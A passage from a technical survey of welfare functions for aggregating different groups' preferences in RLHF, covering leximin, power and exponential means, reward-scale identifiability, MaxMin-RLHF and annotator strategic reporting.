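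Combined with symmetry and Pareto efficiency, Hammond's axiom yields leximin. For example, starting from B, (0.7, 0.7, 0.5), the axiom allows lowering group 1 to 0.55 while raising group 3 to 0.52, and then lowering group 2 to 0.55 while raising group 3 to 0.54. Raising group 3 to 0.55 then gives C and harms nobody, so Pareto efficiency makes C strictly better than B. The Pigou-Dalton principle doesn't support this argument, because it covers only transfers without a leak.

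*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) derives leximin by replacing Hammond's axiom with a strong limit on adding up many people's interests against one person's, and the condition that copying the whole population leaves rankings unchanged. Under the resulting ordering, a slight improvement for one person outweighs large sacrifices by many well-off people. This is much stronger than the original idea that small benefits to many should not always outweigh a serious harm to one.

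Weng finds this priority "debatable", since leximin prefers a list in which everyone has 1 to a list in which one person has 0 and everyone else has 100. Power means with α of 1 or more agree with leximin here, because a single zero makes the mean zero. Gini functions prefer the second list unless δ is below about 0.01. For a given δ, the worst-off group can count only a limited amount more than the second worst-off, however badly off the worst-off group is. People will disagree about whether this limit is an advantage of rank weights or their main defect.

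### Leximin as a limit

No function, continuous or not, can represent leximin on all lists of real numbers by assigning a single number to each list. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* attributes this result to Hervé Moulin. The case of two groups shows why it holds. For every level m, leximin ranks (m, m+1) above (m, m), but below (m′, m′) for any m′ greater than m. A function that represented leximin would therefore need a non-overlapping interval of values for each real number m. Each interval would contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

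On a finite menu of policies with positive utilities, a large enough α nevertheless gives exactly the leximin ranking. The earlier bound for maximin carries over, because the terms before the first place where two sorted lists differ cancel in the alpha-fair sums. If one list has the utility a at that place and the other a smaller utility b, the first list is certain to win when

α > 1 + log n / log(a/b)

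The largest such value over all pairs of policies works for the whole menu. A small enough δ has the same effect for Gini weights. With utilities between 0 and 1, any δ below g/(1+g) is enough, where g is the smallest gap between any two lists at the first position where they differ.

Matching leximin with an alpha-fair sum can require an α too large for computer arithmetic to handle accurately. Leximin ranks (0.1, 0.82, 0.82) above (0.1, 0.8, 1.0), but the alpha-fair sum gives the same ranking only when α exceeds about 29. At α = 30, before division by 1−α, the worst-off group contributes 10²⁹ to each sum, while the other two groups together contribute about 630 in the first list and 650 in the second. Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so the difference is lost to rounding and the sums come out equal. In 32-bit arithmetic, the worst-off group's term exceeds the largest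 representable number by α = 40. Dividing all utilities by the lowest one prevents this overflow but not the rounding. Small values of δ cause similar problems. With ten groups and δ = 0.01, the best-off group has a weight of 10⁻¹⁸.

When there are only a few options, a developer can sort each option's utilities from lowest to highest and compare the lists place by place. For larger problems, Ogryczak maximizes the lowest utility, then the total of the two lowest without reducing the first result, then the total of the three lowest without reducing either earlier result, and so on.

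## What must group rewards measure for the parameter to have a meaning?

Every switch point so far requires a utility of 0.5 to mean the same thing for every group, and preference data do not establish that it does. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so a developer can add a different constant to each group's rewards on each prompt without changing any predicted choice.

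### What comparisons leave open

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy, so a developer with a single reward function can ignore this term. With several groups, the developer can ignore it only when adding the groups' rewards.

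Suppose A, B and C are three possible responses to one prompt, and group 3's fitted rewards are all higher by the same constant.

| Added to group 3's rewards | Best by the sum | Best by Nash welfare | Best by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B | C |
| 0.1 | A | B | B |
| 0.7 | A | A | A |

In all three rows, group 3 chooses B over A 57 percent of the time, so more comparisons would not show which row is right. The constant raises the sum by the same amount for every response, so A stays 0.1 ahead of B. A weighted sum behaves the same way. In the last row, group 3's reward under A is 0.9, the same as the other groups', so the inequality that counted against A is gone.

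Statisticians usually set the constant by convention. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), one linear constraint on the scores is enough if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) estimates separate scores for each cluster of users and makes each cluster's scores sum to zero. This does no harm for predicting choices, but in the example it makes the lowest utility −0.22 under A, −0.02 under B and −0.17 under C, so maximin picks B instead of C.

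In RLHF, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons links responses to different prompts. A reward model still gives every response a number, because it shares its parameters across prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that these numbers can be meaningfully compared only between items connected by similar comparisons in the training data. If annotators never compare responses across two domains, the data give no basis for comparing utilities across them.

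The unit is uncertain too. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) notes that multiplying both the rewards and the noise in people's choices by the same number leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. A fitted reward gap of 1 therefore corresponds to a 73 percent majority, whether the annotators care a little and choose consistently or care a lot and choose erratically. Disagreement inside a group also shrinks its fitted gaps. The unit matters even for the sum. If group 3's true gaps are twice the fitted ones, its utilities become 0.4, 1.0 and 1.1, and B beats A by 2.4 to 2.2. A utilitarian developer can ignore the constants but still has to assume that all groups' choices are equally noisy.

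### The exponential mean

One family of welfare functions depends on differences between utilities, as the Bradley-Terry model does. The exponential mean, which economists call Kolm-Pollak welfare, is

E_k(u) = −(1/k) log(average of exp(−k uᵢ))

The exponential welfare function approaches the average as k goes to 0 and the minimum as k goes to infinity. It weights a small gain to a group at utility u in proportion to exp(−ku). At k = 2, a gain at 0.2 counts about four times as much as one at 0.9, and so does a gain at 5.2 compared with one at 5.9. In the example, A is best up to k ≈ 0.64, B from there to k ≈ 21.4, and C above that.

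An identity links this family to the power means:

log M_p(exp(u₁), …, exp(uₙ)) = E_k(u₁, …, uₙ), with p = −k, so α = 1 + k

The exponential mean of the rewards u with parameter k is the logarithm of the power mean of exp(u) with exponent −k, because raising exp(u) to the power −k gives exp(−ku). At k = 0, the power mean is the geometric mean, and its logarithm is the plain average of u. Nash welfare computed on exponentiated rewards is therefore the utilitarian rule on the rewards themselves.

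Exponentiated rewards are an ordinary way to describe the same data, since the Bradley-Terry probability equals exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))). But when α is below 1, a power mean of exponentiated rewards favours inequality in the rewards. At α = 0, it ranks rewards of 3 and 0 above rewards of 2 and 2, because e³ + 1 is about 21 and 2e² is about 15. If a developer reports only that α = 0.5, readers learn little about how the method treats inequality, because they also need to know which numbers went into the formula. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* avoids this ambiguity by applying the exponential mean directly to rewards.

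### Which rules ignore which changes

The table shows whether each rule's ranking always stays the same under four kinds of change to the utilities. A common change is the same for every group, and all scaling factors are positive. The rows for Nash welfare and other power means assume positive utilities.

| Rule | Common shift | Common rescaling | Group-specific shift | Group-specific rescaling |
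|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nash welfare (α = 1) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Other power means | no | yes | no | no |
| Exponential mean | yes | no | no | no |
| Generalized Gini with unequal weights | yes | yes | no | no |
| Maximin and leximin | yes | yes | no | no |

The switch points in the example show the consequences of a "no" in the first two columns. Each cell below gives the parameter values at which the best choice changes from A to B and from B to C.

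| Rule | Original utilities | 1 added to every utility | Every utility doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean (α) | 0.33 and 12 | about 1 and 33 | 0.33 and 12 |
| Exponential mean (k) | 0.64 and 21.4 | 0.64 and 21.4 | 0.32 and 10.7 |
| Gini weights (δ) | 0.82 and 0.26 | 0.82 and 0.26 | 0.82 and 0.26 |

The exponential mean depends on the units of reward, but if rewards double, halving k restores the old rule exactly. In the power-mean family, no change to α exactly undoes adding a constant to the utilities, because the constant changes the ratios between them. With a large constant, a power mean behaves almost like an exponential mean with k equal to α divided by the constant. If the developer added 100 to every utility, the switch points would be at about α = 64 and α = 2,150, so any ordinary value of α would pick A, as the sum does.

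Economists have also worked in the opposite direction, starting with the changes to utilities that carry no information and finding the rules that are unaffected by them. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) surveys the results. If each person's utilities can be shifted and rescaled separately, no symmetric rule always ranks an option higher when it makes everyone better off. This is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which Amartya Sen extended to utilities that measure the strength of each person's own preferences. The result assumes that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities under those two options.

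Suppose next that gains are comparable across groups but levels are not, so adding a different constant to each group's utilities must not change the ranking. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, showed that a symmetric and Pareto efficient rule must then rank outcomes by the sum of utilities. They adapted the argument from John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty. Take the lists (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting 0.2 from group 1's utilities and 0.5 from group 2's turns them into (0, 0.3) and (0.3, 0). These differ only in which group gets which utility, so a symmetric rule ranks them equally. Since the subtraction must not change the ranking, the original lists must rank equally too. Repeating such steps shows that any two lists with the same sum are equally good, however unequal one of them is. A symmetric rule that ignores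 these constants therefore cannot be averse to inequality.

When each group's positive utilities can be rescaled by a separate multiplier, the corresponding result gives Nash welfare. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) prove this in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, using the exponential link described above. Taking logarithms turns each group's multiplier into an added constant, so the rule has to be a sum of logarithms.

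More rules are possible if the ranking of outcomes only has to stay the same under changes applied equally to every group's rewards. The theorems below cover symmetric, Pareto efficient rules for three or more groups that are also continuous and separable, meaning that unaffected groups make no difference. If adding the same constant to every reward must leave the ranking unchanged, the rule must be an exponential mean. If multiplying every reward by the same positive constant must leave it unchanged, the rule must be of the power-mean type. Blackorby and Donaldson (1982) first established these two results in *Ratio-Scale and Translation-Scale Full Interpersonal Comparability without Domain Restrictions*. If the ranking must stay the same under both changes, only the sum remains. Even then, leximin becomes possible if the rule need not be continuous, and generalized Gini functions become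 possible if it need only be separable among lists that rank the groups in the same order.

According to Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, the sum requires gains and losses to be comparable between people, maximin requires comparable levels, and Atkinson's functions require comparable ratios. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, adds that comparing ratios requires an independent norm to serve as zero. He suspects that people understand "A is better off than B" much more easily than "A is three times as well off as B". Bradley-Terry data can at best make gains comparable between groups, and only if the groups' choices are equally noisy. The data contain no information about levels, which maximin and leximin depend on entirely.

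Gini weights have the advantage that both switch points in the second table stay the same, but Roberts shows that this stability restricts how a rule can treat inequality. Suppose that (10, 10) and (8, 14) are equally good. If a rule's rankings don't change under common shifts and rescaling, it must also rank (10, 10) equally with (9, 12) and with (6, 18), because the deviations from equality are only halved or doubled. How it ranks large inequalities therefore follows from how it ranks small ones. A developer who wants to tolerate small gaps and resist large ones has to use a rule whose rankings can change under a common shift or common rescaling.

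Morreau and Weymark object that this framework confuses a change of unit with a real change in people's lives. They imagine a planner who prefers (40, 70) to (50, 50) for its higher sum but would give priority to the worst-off if anyone fell below a fixed standard. If everyone's well-being really halves, the options become (20, 35) and (25, 25), and the planner prefers the second. If the planner then halves the unit of measurement, the numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50), and the standard framework requires the planner to switch back, although nobody's life has improved. Morreau and Weymark solve this by making the scale an explicit input to the rule. The theorems therefore allow a developer to use any value of α or k if the scale has a stated meaning, such as a written description of what 0 and 1 stand for, but not to carry that value over to a new reward model without checking that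 its scale is the same.

### Rewards near and below zero

Fitted rewards are often negative, which breaks the power-mean formulas. At α = 0.5, they require the square root of a negative number. Nash welfare multiplies the utilities together, so two negative utilities give a positive product, and (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5) scores higher than (0.4, 0.4, 0.5). At α = 2, the score is −Σ 1/u. Lowering group 3's utility from 0.1 to −0.1 while the others stay at 0.9 raises this score from −12.2 to 7.8.

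Rewards from DPO have this problem because some of them are negative whenever training changes the policy. DPO's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the trained policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates the theorem that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of this form. Probabilities add up to 1, so if training raises the probabilities of some responses, it must lower those of others, which then have negative implicit rewards.

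Blackorby and Bossert extend the power means to negative utilities by adding up u^r for positive utilities and subtracting b(−u)^r for negative ones, with r and b above 0. When r is below 1, this version favours inequality among people with negative utility. For example, with r = 0.5 and b = 1, it ranks (−2, 0) above (−1, −1). When r is above 1, it favours inequality among people with positive utility. It avoids favouring inequality only when r = 1 and b is at least 1, and it is then just a sum in which negative utilities may get extra weight. Clipping every negative reward to a small positive number makes the usual formulas work, but the objective then does not change when a group's reward rises from −3 to −1. The exponential mean accepts negative rewards without adjustment.

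Small positive utilities also cause trouble, because they can magnify measurement errors. The geometric mean of 1 and 0.01 is 0.1, but if the second utility is really 0.02, the mean is 0.14, so an error of 0.01 in one group's utility changes welfare by about 0.04. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, prove that errors of at most ε in every utility change the exponential mean by at most ε. Their bound for power means is ε times the highest possible utility divided by the lowest, which grows without limit as the lowest approaches zero. This bound is loose for α well above 1. With three groups and α = 2, the change is never more than 3ε.

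### Ways to fix the zero and the unit

A developer can subtract each group's average reward under a baseline policy, which cancels any constant in that group's rewards. This assumes that the groups are equally well off under the baseline policy. Suppose their true utilities there are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. After the subtraction, B gives the groups 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so group 3 looks best off although it is still the worst off, and maximin picks B instead of C. The rule now equalizes improvements over the baseline. That may be the aim when deciding how to share the benefits of further training, but it hides existing disadvantages. The value assigned to the baseline also matters. If this value is 0, any policy that makes a group worse off than the baseline gives that group a negative utility. If it is 1, all utilities are higher by 1, with the effect on α described above.

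*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) subtracts each party's lowest reward on each prompt, then multiplies the results across parties. It mentions a reference policy's reward as an alternative to the lowest reward. The idea comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, where each party has a minimum it will accept. With Nash welfare, adding a constant to a party's rewards or changing their unit doesn't affect the choice. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the ranking of two responses now also depends on the worst response.

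That dependence can have perverse effects. Subtracting each group's minimum from the example gives (0.35, 0.35, 0) for A, (0.15, 0.15, 0.3) for B and (0, 0, 0.35) for C, and Nash welfare picks B. Adding a fourth possible response worth (0.5, 0.5, −3), which is terrible for group 3, changes the three to (0.4, 0.4, 3.2), (0.2, 0.2, 3.5) and (0.05, 0.05, 3.55). Nash welfare then picks A, the worst of the original three for group 3. A language model can always produce some terrible response, and the reward model must estimate how terrible it is from comparisons that probably never included it.

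In a later version, *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong and colleagues drop the subtraction. They assume that rewards are linear in known features and add the same constant to every reward, large enough to make them all positive. They acknowledge that different constants may lead to different policies and that their guarantees hold only for the constant chosen. The linear form has no separate intercept for each group, so it also excludes, by assumption, the group-specific constants that comparisons can't determine.

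**Standardizing and scaling to [0, 1].** The developer can instead give each group's rewards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, or set each group's worst response to 0 and its best to 1. Adding up utilities on the second scale is called relative utilitarianism. d'Aspremont and Gevers note in its favour in their 2002 chapter that two people with the same preferences then count equally, whereas a plain sum depends on scales that the theory provides no way to choose. Both methods treat every group as having the same amount at stake. In the college-advice example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which has only two answers, scaling to [0, 1] changes the high-income customers' gain of 0.05 to a gain of 1 and the low-income students' loss of 0.6 to a loss of 1. The 80 percent majority then wins, which is the result that separate group utilities were supposed to prevent. Standardizing has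 the same effect here and also makes some rewards negative, which rules out power means.

Roberts describes how economists build comparable utilities from facts other than preferences between the options. A money-metric utility, for example, is the income that would make a person equally well off in a fixed benchmark situation. This replaces the unknown constants with the assumption that equal incomes in that situation mean equal well-being. Roberts also discusses Sen's idea of partial comparability, which ranks two options only if all the utility functions compatible with what is known agree on the ranking.

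Under partial comparability, a developer can test a choice by varying the uncertain constants and seeing whether the choice changes. In the example, Nash welfare picks B for any constant between −0.2 and 0.26 added to group 3's utilities. The lower limit is where the group's utility under A reaches zero. Maximin switches from C to B at a constant of 0.05. A developer who knows group 3's zero point to within 0.1 can therefore rely on the Nash choice but not on the maximin one.

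## How does the parameter affect the training of reward models?

A developer can apply the parameter after fitting the reward models, when a welfare function combines the groups' separate rewards into one number, or during fitting, when a similar function combines the groups' prediction errors. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, by Chanwoo Park and colleagues, is one of the earliest full treatments of combined rewards.

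### One reward per person

Park and colleagues fit a reward for each annotator instead of each group. Few annotators give enough comparisons to train a reward model of their own, so they all share most of the model. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, and a shared function condenses this list into a few features. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights specific to that annotator. Training fits the shared function and all the weights together. With a list of 4,096 numbers and 1,000 annotators, separate linear models need about 4.1 million parameters, while a model with ten shared linear features needs about 51,000.

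The second step combines people's rewards for each response with the exponential mean, whose parameter k is −α in the paper's notation. The paper also allows negative values of k, which favour the best-off. It justifies the family with six axioms: monotonicity (also called Pareto efficiency), symmetry, independence of unconcerned agents (separability), translation independence (adding a constant to the rewards leaves the ranking unchanged), the Pigou-Dalton principle, and continuity (small changes in rewards do not cause jumps in the ranking).

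The axioms other than the Pigou-Dalton principle leave only exponential means, as in Blackorby and Donaldson's theorem. Adding the principle excludes negative k. The appendix states translation independence with a separate constant for each person, but that version would leave only the sum, as d'Aspremont and Gevers showed, so the axiom has to mean the same constant for everyone.

The main guarantee concerns the policy that comes out of training. It compares this policy with any target policy, such as the best one, by their average combined reward under people's true rewards. Leaving out constants and a small regularization term, the gap is with high probability at most

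coverage × √(size of the shared model / all comparisons + (number of features + log of the number of people) / comparisons per person)

The coverage factor is large if the target policy often gives responses unlike those in the data. Adding annotators shrinks the first term under the root but not the second. Park and colleagues also prove that, for any k, no method can avoid a gap of order √(features / comparisons per person) in the worst case, so extra annotators cannot make up for having few comparisons from each.

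The constant in the upper bound depends on k, and the proof assumes that it is finite when it is infinite unless k = 0. This gap arises because the data limit the errors in reward differences, but the exponential mean also depends on the level of the rewards. For example, rewards of 1 and 0 differ by as much as rewards of 0 and −1, but at k = 1 the exponentials exp(−r) differ by 0.63 in the first case and 1.72 in the second. For values of k other than 0, the bound needs a further assumption that fixes the level of each person's rewards.

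The experiments support using personal rewards more than they support any choice of k. Park and colleagues used 5,373 training comparisons from each of the five most active annotators in a dataset of Reddit summaries. With an 8-billion-parameter model, personal rewards predicted held-out choices significantly better than one pooled reward. A separate experiment trained summarizers with k at ∞, 1, 0, −1 and −∞, but it combined rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence instead of different people's rewards. The paper prints sample summaries but no scores for the three rewards, so readers cannot tell whether a higher k raised the lowest one.

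### Pooling choice probabilities

Annotators could also say how strongly they lean towards each answer. Park and colleagues propose asking each annotator to give a probability to every answer on a list. They pool these by taking the power mean of the annotators' probabilities for each answer, with exponent p = −k, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

Their theorem connects this to rewards through the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer lists. In this model, the probability that a person chooses an answer is its exponentiated reward divided by S, the sum of the exponentiated rewards on the list. The theorem states that pooling the probabilities gives the same result as applying the model to the exponential mean of the rewards. This follows from the identity linking exponential means of rewards to power means of exponentiated rewards. If S is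 the same for everyone, dividing by it changes every answer's power mean by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

The theorem assumes only that people's rewards have a common lower bound, which does not make S equal across people. Suppose two people have probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8) for two answers. At the minimum end, pooling takes the lower probability for each answer, (0.2, 0.4), and rescales it to (1/3, 2/3). If S is 1 for both people, taking the minimum of their rewards gives the same result. If all of the first person's rewards are then lowered by log 4, about 1.39, her probabilities stay the same, but her exponentiated rewards fall to (0.15, 0.1). These are the lowest for both answers, so the minimum of the rewards now gives (0.6, 0.4). Pooling probabilities therefore sets each person's zero point by convention. S affects the result unless k = 0.

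Pooling can also replace the reward model. The paper's variant of DPO picks the "chosen" answer in each pair at random, according to the pooled probabilities, and otherwise trains as usual.

### Strategic reporting

An annotator who knows the rule may gain by exaggerating. Park and colleagues give an example at the minimum end, where one labeler believes (0.6, 0.4) and all the others believe (0.2, 0.8). Honest reports again pool to (1/3, 2/3). If the first labeler instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the lower probabilities for the two options are 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to her true belief of (0.6, 0.4). A report of (0.99, 0.01) would move the result past her belief, to (0.95, 0.05).

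The number of honest labelers makes no difference under the minimum, which does not depend on how many people hold a view. At k = 0 the number matters a great deal, and with 100 labelers the same false report of (13/15, 2/15) moves the first answer's probability only from 0.203 to 0.205.

To remove the incentive to lie, the paper adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each participant for the harm she causes the others. It assumes that each labeler wants to minimize the distance between her true opinion and the pooled result, plus her payment. The pooling rule picks the result with the smallest total distance from all reports. Each labeler then pays the amount by which her report raises the result's total distance from the others' reports above the minimum possible. She cannot influence that minimum, so she does best when the result minimizes the total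 distance from her true opinion and the others' reports. The rule picks that result if she reports honestly, so she cannot do better by lying, whatever the others report.

If k = 1 and there are three labelers, one with (0.6, 0.4) and two with (0.2, 0.8), honest reports pool to (0.3, 0.7). The first labeler's distance from the result is 0.19 and she pays 0.06. If she instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the result moves to (0.47, 0.53) and her distance falls to 0.03, but her payment rises to 0.46.

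The distance in this calculation is a variant of the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and its formula is different for each k. Honesty is the best strategy only if labelers care about the distance that matches the developer's k, so a developer who raises k from 1 to 5 has to assume that labelers now care about a different distance. The proof also does not cover the minimum itself, where the example shows how much a labeler can achieve by lying. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the payments as a tax, or that companies could build them into annotators' pay.

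### How errors in the rewards carry over

Fitted rewards contain errors even when the feedback is honest. Pardeshi and colleagues proved that the resulting error in the exponential mean is never larger than the largest error in the rewards. The same is true of the average, the minimum and any generalized Gini function whose weights add up to 1, because each of these rises by exactly ε when every reward rises by ε, and by no more than ε when some rewards rise by less.

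How sensitive a power mean M is to errors in utilities near zero depends on α. With n groups, a small change in group i's utility uᵢ changes M by (1/n)(M/uᵢ)^α times as much. If α is above 0 and at most 1 (0 ≤ p < 1), this factor grows without limit as uᵢ approaches zero. If α is above 1, M shrinks along with the lowest utility, and errors of at most ε in every group change M by at most n^(1/(α−1)) × ε. For three groups, this bound is 59,049 × ε at α = 1.1 but only 1.3 × ε at α = 5. Nash welfare (α = 1) lies between the sum and the minimum in this family, but near zero it is far more sensitive to errors than either.

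A different weakness of the minimum is that it depends on one group's estimate. Under policy B, with utilities (0.7, 0.7, 0.5), group 3's error has a weight of 33 percent in the exponential mean at k = 0, 58 percent at k = 5 and 96 percent at k = 20. The worst-off group is often the one with the least data. Suppose group 3 gave 10 percent of the comparisons and the other two gave 45 percent each. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so if group 3's reward has a standard error of 0.1, the other groups' rewards each have one of about 0.047. If the errors are independent, the combined reward has a standard error of 0.04 at k = 0, 0.06 at k = 5 and 0.10 at k = 20.

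Noise also lowers the estimated minimum on average, most of all when the groups are nearly equal. If each group's estimate has an independent standard error of 0.1, the lowest of the three estimates averages about 0.47 for policy C, although every group's true utility is 0.55. For policy B, the true minimum is 0.5 and the lowest estimate averages about 0.49. Maximin would pick C using the true utilities, but it picks B more often than not using these estimates.

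### MaxMin-RLHF and small minorities

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) implements the maximin end of the range. Its method does not require predefined groups. It assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts her choices, refits each model to the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. During policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

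They first tested a single reward model on two groups of simulated users. When the groups were equally large, it predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When one group was ten times as large as the other, it predicted 72 percent of the majority's choices but only 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80 percent of the simulated feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20 percent favoured short ones. Training with a single reward model led to positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF led to positive and short ones. A larger test used a 7-billion-parameter model and three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 simulating the users. The fairest comparison is with a single reward model trained on evenly split users, because the users for MaxMin-RLHF seem to have been evenly split too. Compared with that model, MaxMin-RLHF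 raised the lower of the two groups' win rates against the base model from 52.0 to 57.5 percent, from 53.7 to 54.5 percent and from 52.6 to 55.6 percent in the three pairs. The test had only 50 prompts, so the smaller gains may be noise. It also did not show how the method performs when one group is small.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with minority shares between 1 and 20 percent. The minority's scores fell as its share shrank, and came close to the majority's only at about 20 percent, the share in the original test. MaxMin-RLHF still optimizes for the minority's reward when the minority is small, but it has less data for learning that reward.

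Mukherjee and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the shared features used by Park and colleagues. Comparisons from all groups train a common layer, and each group has its own weights on top. They tested it on film reviews, where the groups had different preferences, and on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), where the majority mainly wanted brief answers and the minority mainly wanted guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score with separate and with shared reward models. The last row is for a maximin policy trained on the true rewards.

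| Minority share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing a layer helped on the reviews at every minority size tested. On the mathematics problems, it helped for minorities of up to 10 percent and hurt slightly at 15 and 20 percent, perhaps because a larger minority has enough data of its own and loses some detail in the common layer. The separate models' scores on these problems are also erratic, with a lower score at 5 percent than at 1 percent. Neither method performed nearly as well as the policy trained on true rewards.

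Mukherjee and colleagues also state a bound on every group's reward error that shrinks as the total number of comparisons from all groups grows. This cannot be right for very small groups, since a group that gave no comparisons could have any weights on the shared features. The bounds of Park and colleagues are more plausible because they include a term for each person's own data.

### Combining losses instead of rewards

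The parameter can also enter while the developer is still fitting the reward model. Let ℓᵢ be the model's average loss on group i's comparisons. Instead of the total loss, the developer can minimize a power mean of the group losses:

(average of ℓᵢ^q)^(1/q), with q ≥ 1

The computer scientist Cyrus Cousins calls the power mean of the groups' losses "malfare", the counterpart of welfare for quantities that should be low. When the exponent q is 1, malfare is the average of the groups' losses, and as q grows it approaches the highest loss of any group. An exponent below 1 would favour unequal losses.

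Suppose group 1 prefers response y to y′ 90 percent of the time and group 2 does so 30 percent of the time, and group 1 gave nine tenths of the comparisons. A reward model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled comparisons predicts that y is preferred 84 percent of the time. With q = 1, both groups count equally and the prediction is 60 percent. As q goes to infinity, the prediction approaches 50 percent, where the two groups' losses are equal. In that limit, the model gives both responses the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either one when the policy is trained.

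The parameter q matters only when groups share reward model weights. If each group has a separate model, minimizing each loss on its own also minimizes every power mean of the losses. Losses have the advantage of a common zero, since a loss of 0 means perfect prediction for any group. But they measure only how well the model predicts a group's choices, and a policy can serve a group badly even if those predictions are perfect. A high q also gives more weight to groups with higher losses, even when those losses cannot be reduced. If one group's annotators choose at random, its loss cannot fall below log 2 (about 0.69), and a developer who minimizes the worst group's loss may reduce accuracy for everyone else without helping that group.

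*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a fairness parameter to individual training examples. It treats the reward gap between the chosen and rejected response in each comparison as a resource to share out, and adds a term to the training objective that favours equal gaps. The term comes from the family of fairness measures in *An Axiomatic Theory of Fairness*. As the parameter ranged from −5 to 10 in DPO training, the model's length-corrected win rate against a reference model stayed between 19.7 and 20.5 percent, compared with 16.7 percent without the term. Adding the term mattered much more than the value of its parameter. The experiment did not measure how well the models served different groups of people.

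### When only rankings are available

Sometimes a developer knows only how each person ranks the responses. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, work out which voting rule then gives the highest expected power mean of people's utilities. They assume that each person's utilities are independent random draws from the same distribution, which favours no response in advance. As the number of voters grows, the best rule is a positional scoring rule, under which a response earns points for its place in each person's ranking. The points for place j are the expected value of

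(U^p − 1)/p, or log U when p = 0

where U is the utility of a person's j-th choice.

With three responses and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, this gives 1, 0.5 and 0 points at p = 1, which is the Borda count. At p = 0 (Nash welfare), second place earns 0.67 points instead of 0.5. As p falls further, the gaps between the upper places shrink relative to the gap above last place. If utilities are also independent across responses and stay above some positive minimum, the rule approaches veto, where the response with the fewest last places wins. As p goes to infinity, the rule approaches plurality, where the response with the most first places wins.

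Pooled Bradley-Terry training also ranks responses by Borda count, so under these assumptions it scores well on the sum of utilities. A developer with a higher α would have to give more weight to avoiding responses that people rank last. In simulations with 100 voters and 20 alternatives, no standard voting rule was close to the best for every value of p.

The assumption of independent voters is a serious limitation for work on groups because it excludes a minority whose members share the same tastes, the kind of group inequality aversion is supposed to protect. Armstrong and Mattei relaxed this assumption in simulations that place voters and alternatives at random points in a space, with utility falling as distance grows. In most of these cases, the best scores differed considerably from those the formula gives. When the points filled a cube, the Borda count did almost as well as the best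 scores they could find, whatever the value of p.

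## How does the parameter affect policy optimization?

Once every group has a reward model, the developer must choose where to apply the welfare function in policy training. It can combine the groups' rewards for each response (response-level aggregation) or each group's average reward under the whole policy (policy-level aggregation). At α = 0 the two are equivalent, because the sum of the averages equals the average of the sums, but at any higher α they can produce very different models.

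### Single responses and whole policies

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) to two groups. Response-level maximin scores them 0, 0 and 0.4, so the trained policy always gives the third. Policy-level maximin compares the groups' average values under each policy, so it prefers an even mixture of the first two responses, which gives each group 0.5 on average instead of 0.4. With power means, response-level aggregation switches to the third response at α ≈ 0.24, while policy-level aggregation does not choose it at any α.

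Neither answer is obviously right. Someone who uses the model every day may not mind a mixture, since good and bad responses average out, but someone who asks one important question has an even chance of getting a response worth nothing to her. Policy-level aggregation doesn't account for this kind of inequality, and it lets one topic compensate for another. A policy could serve only group 1 well on questions about religion and only group 2 well on questions about taxes, and still be scored as perfectly equal.

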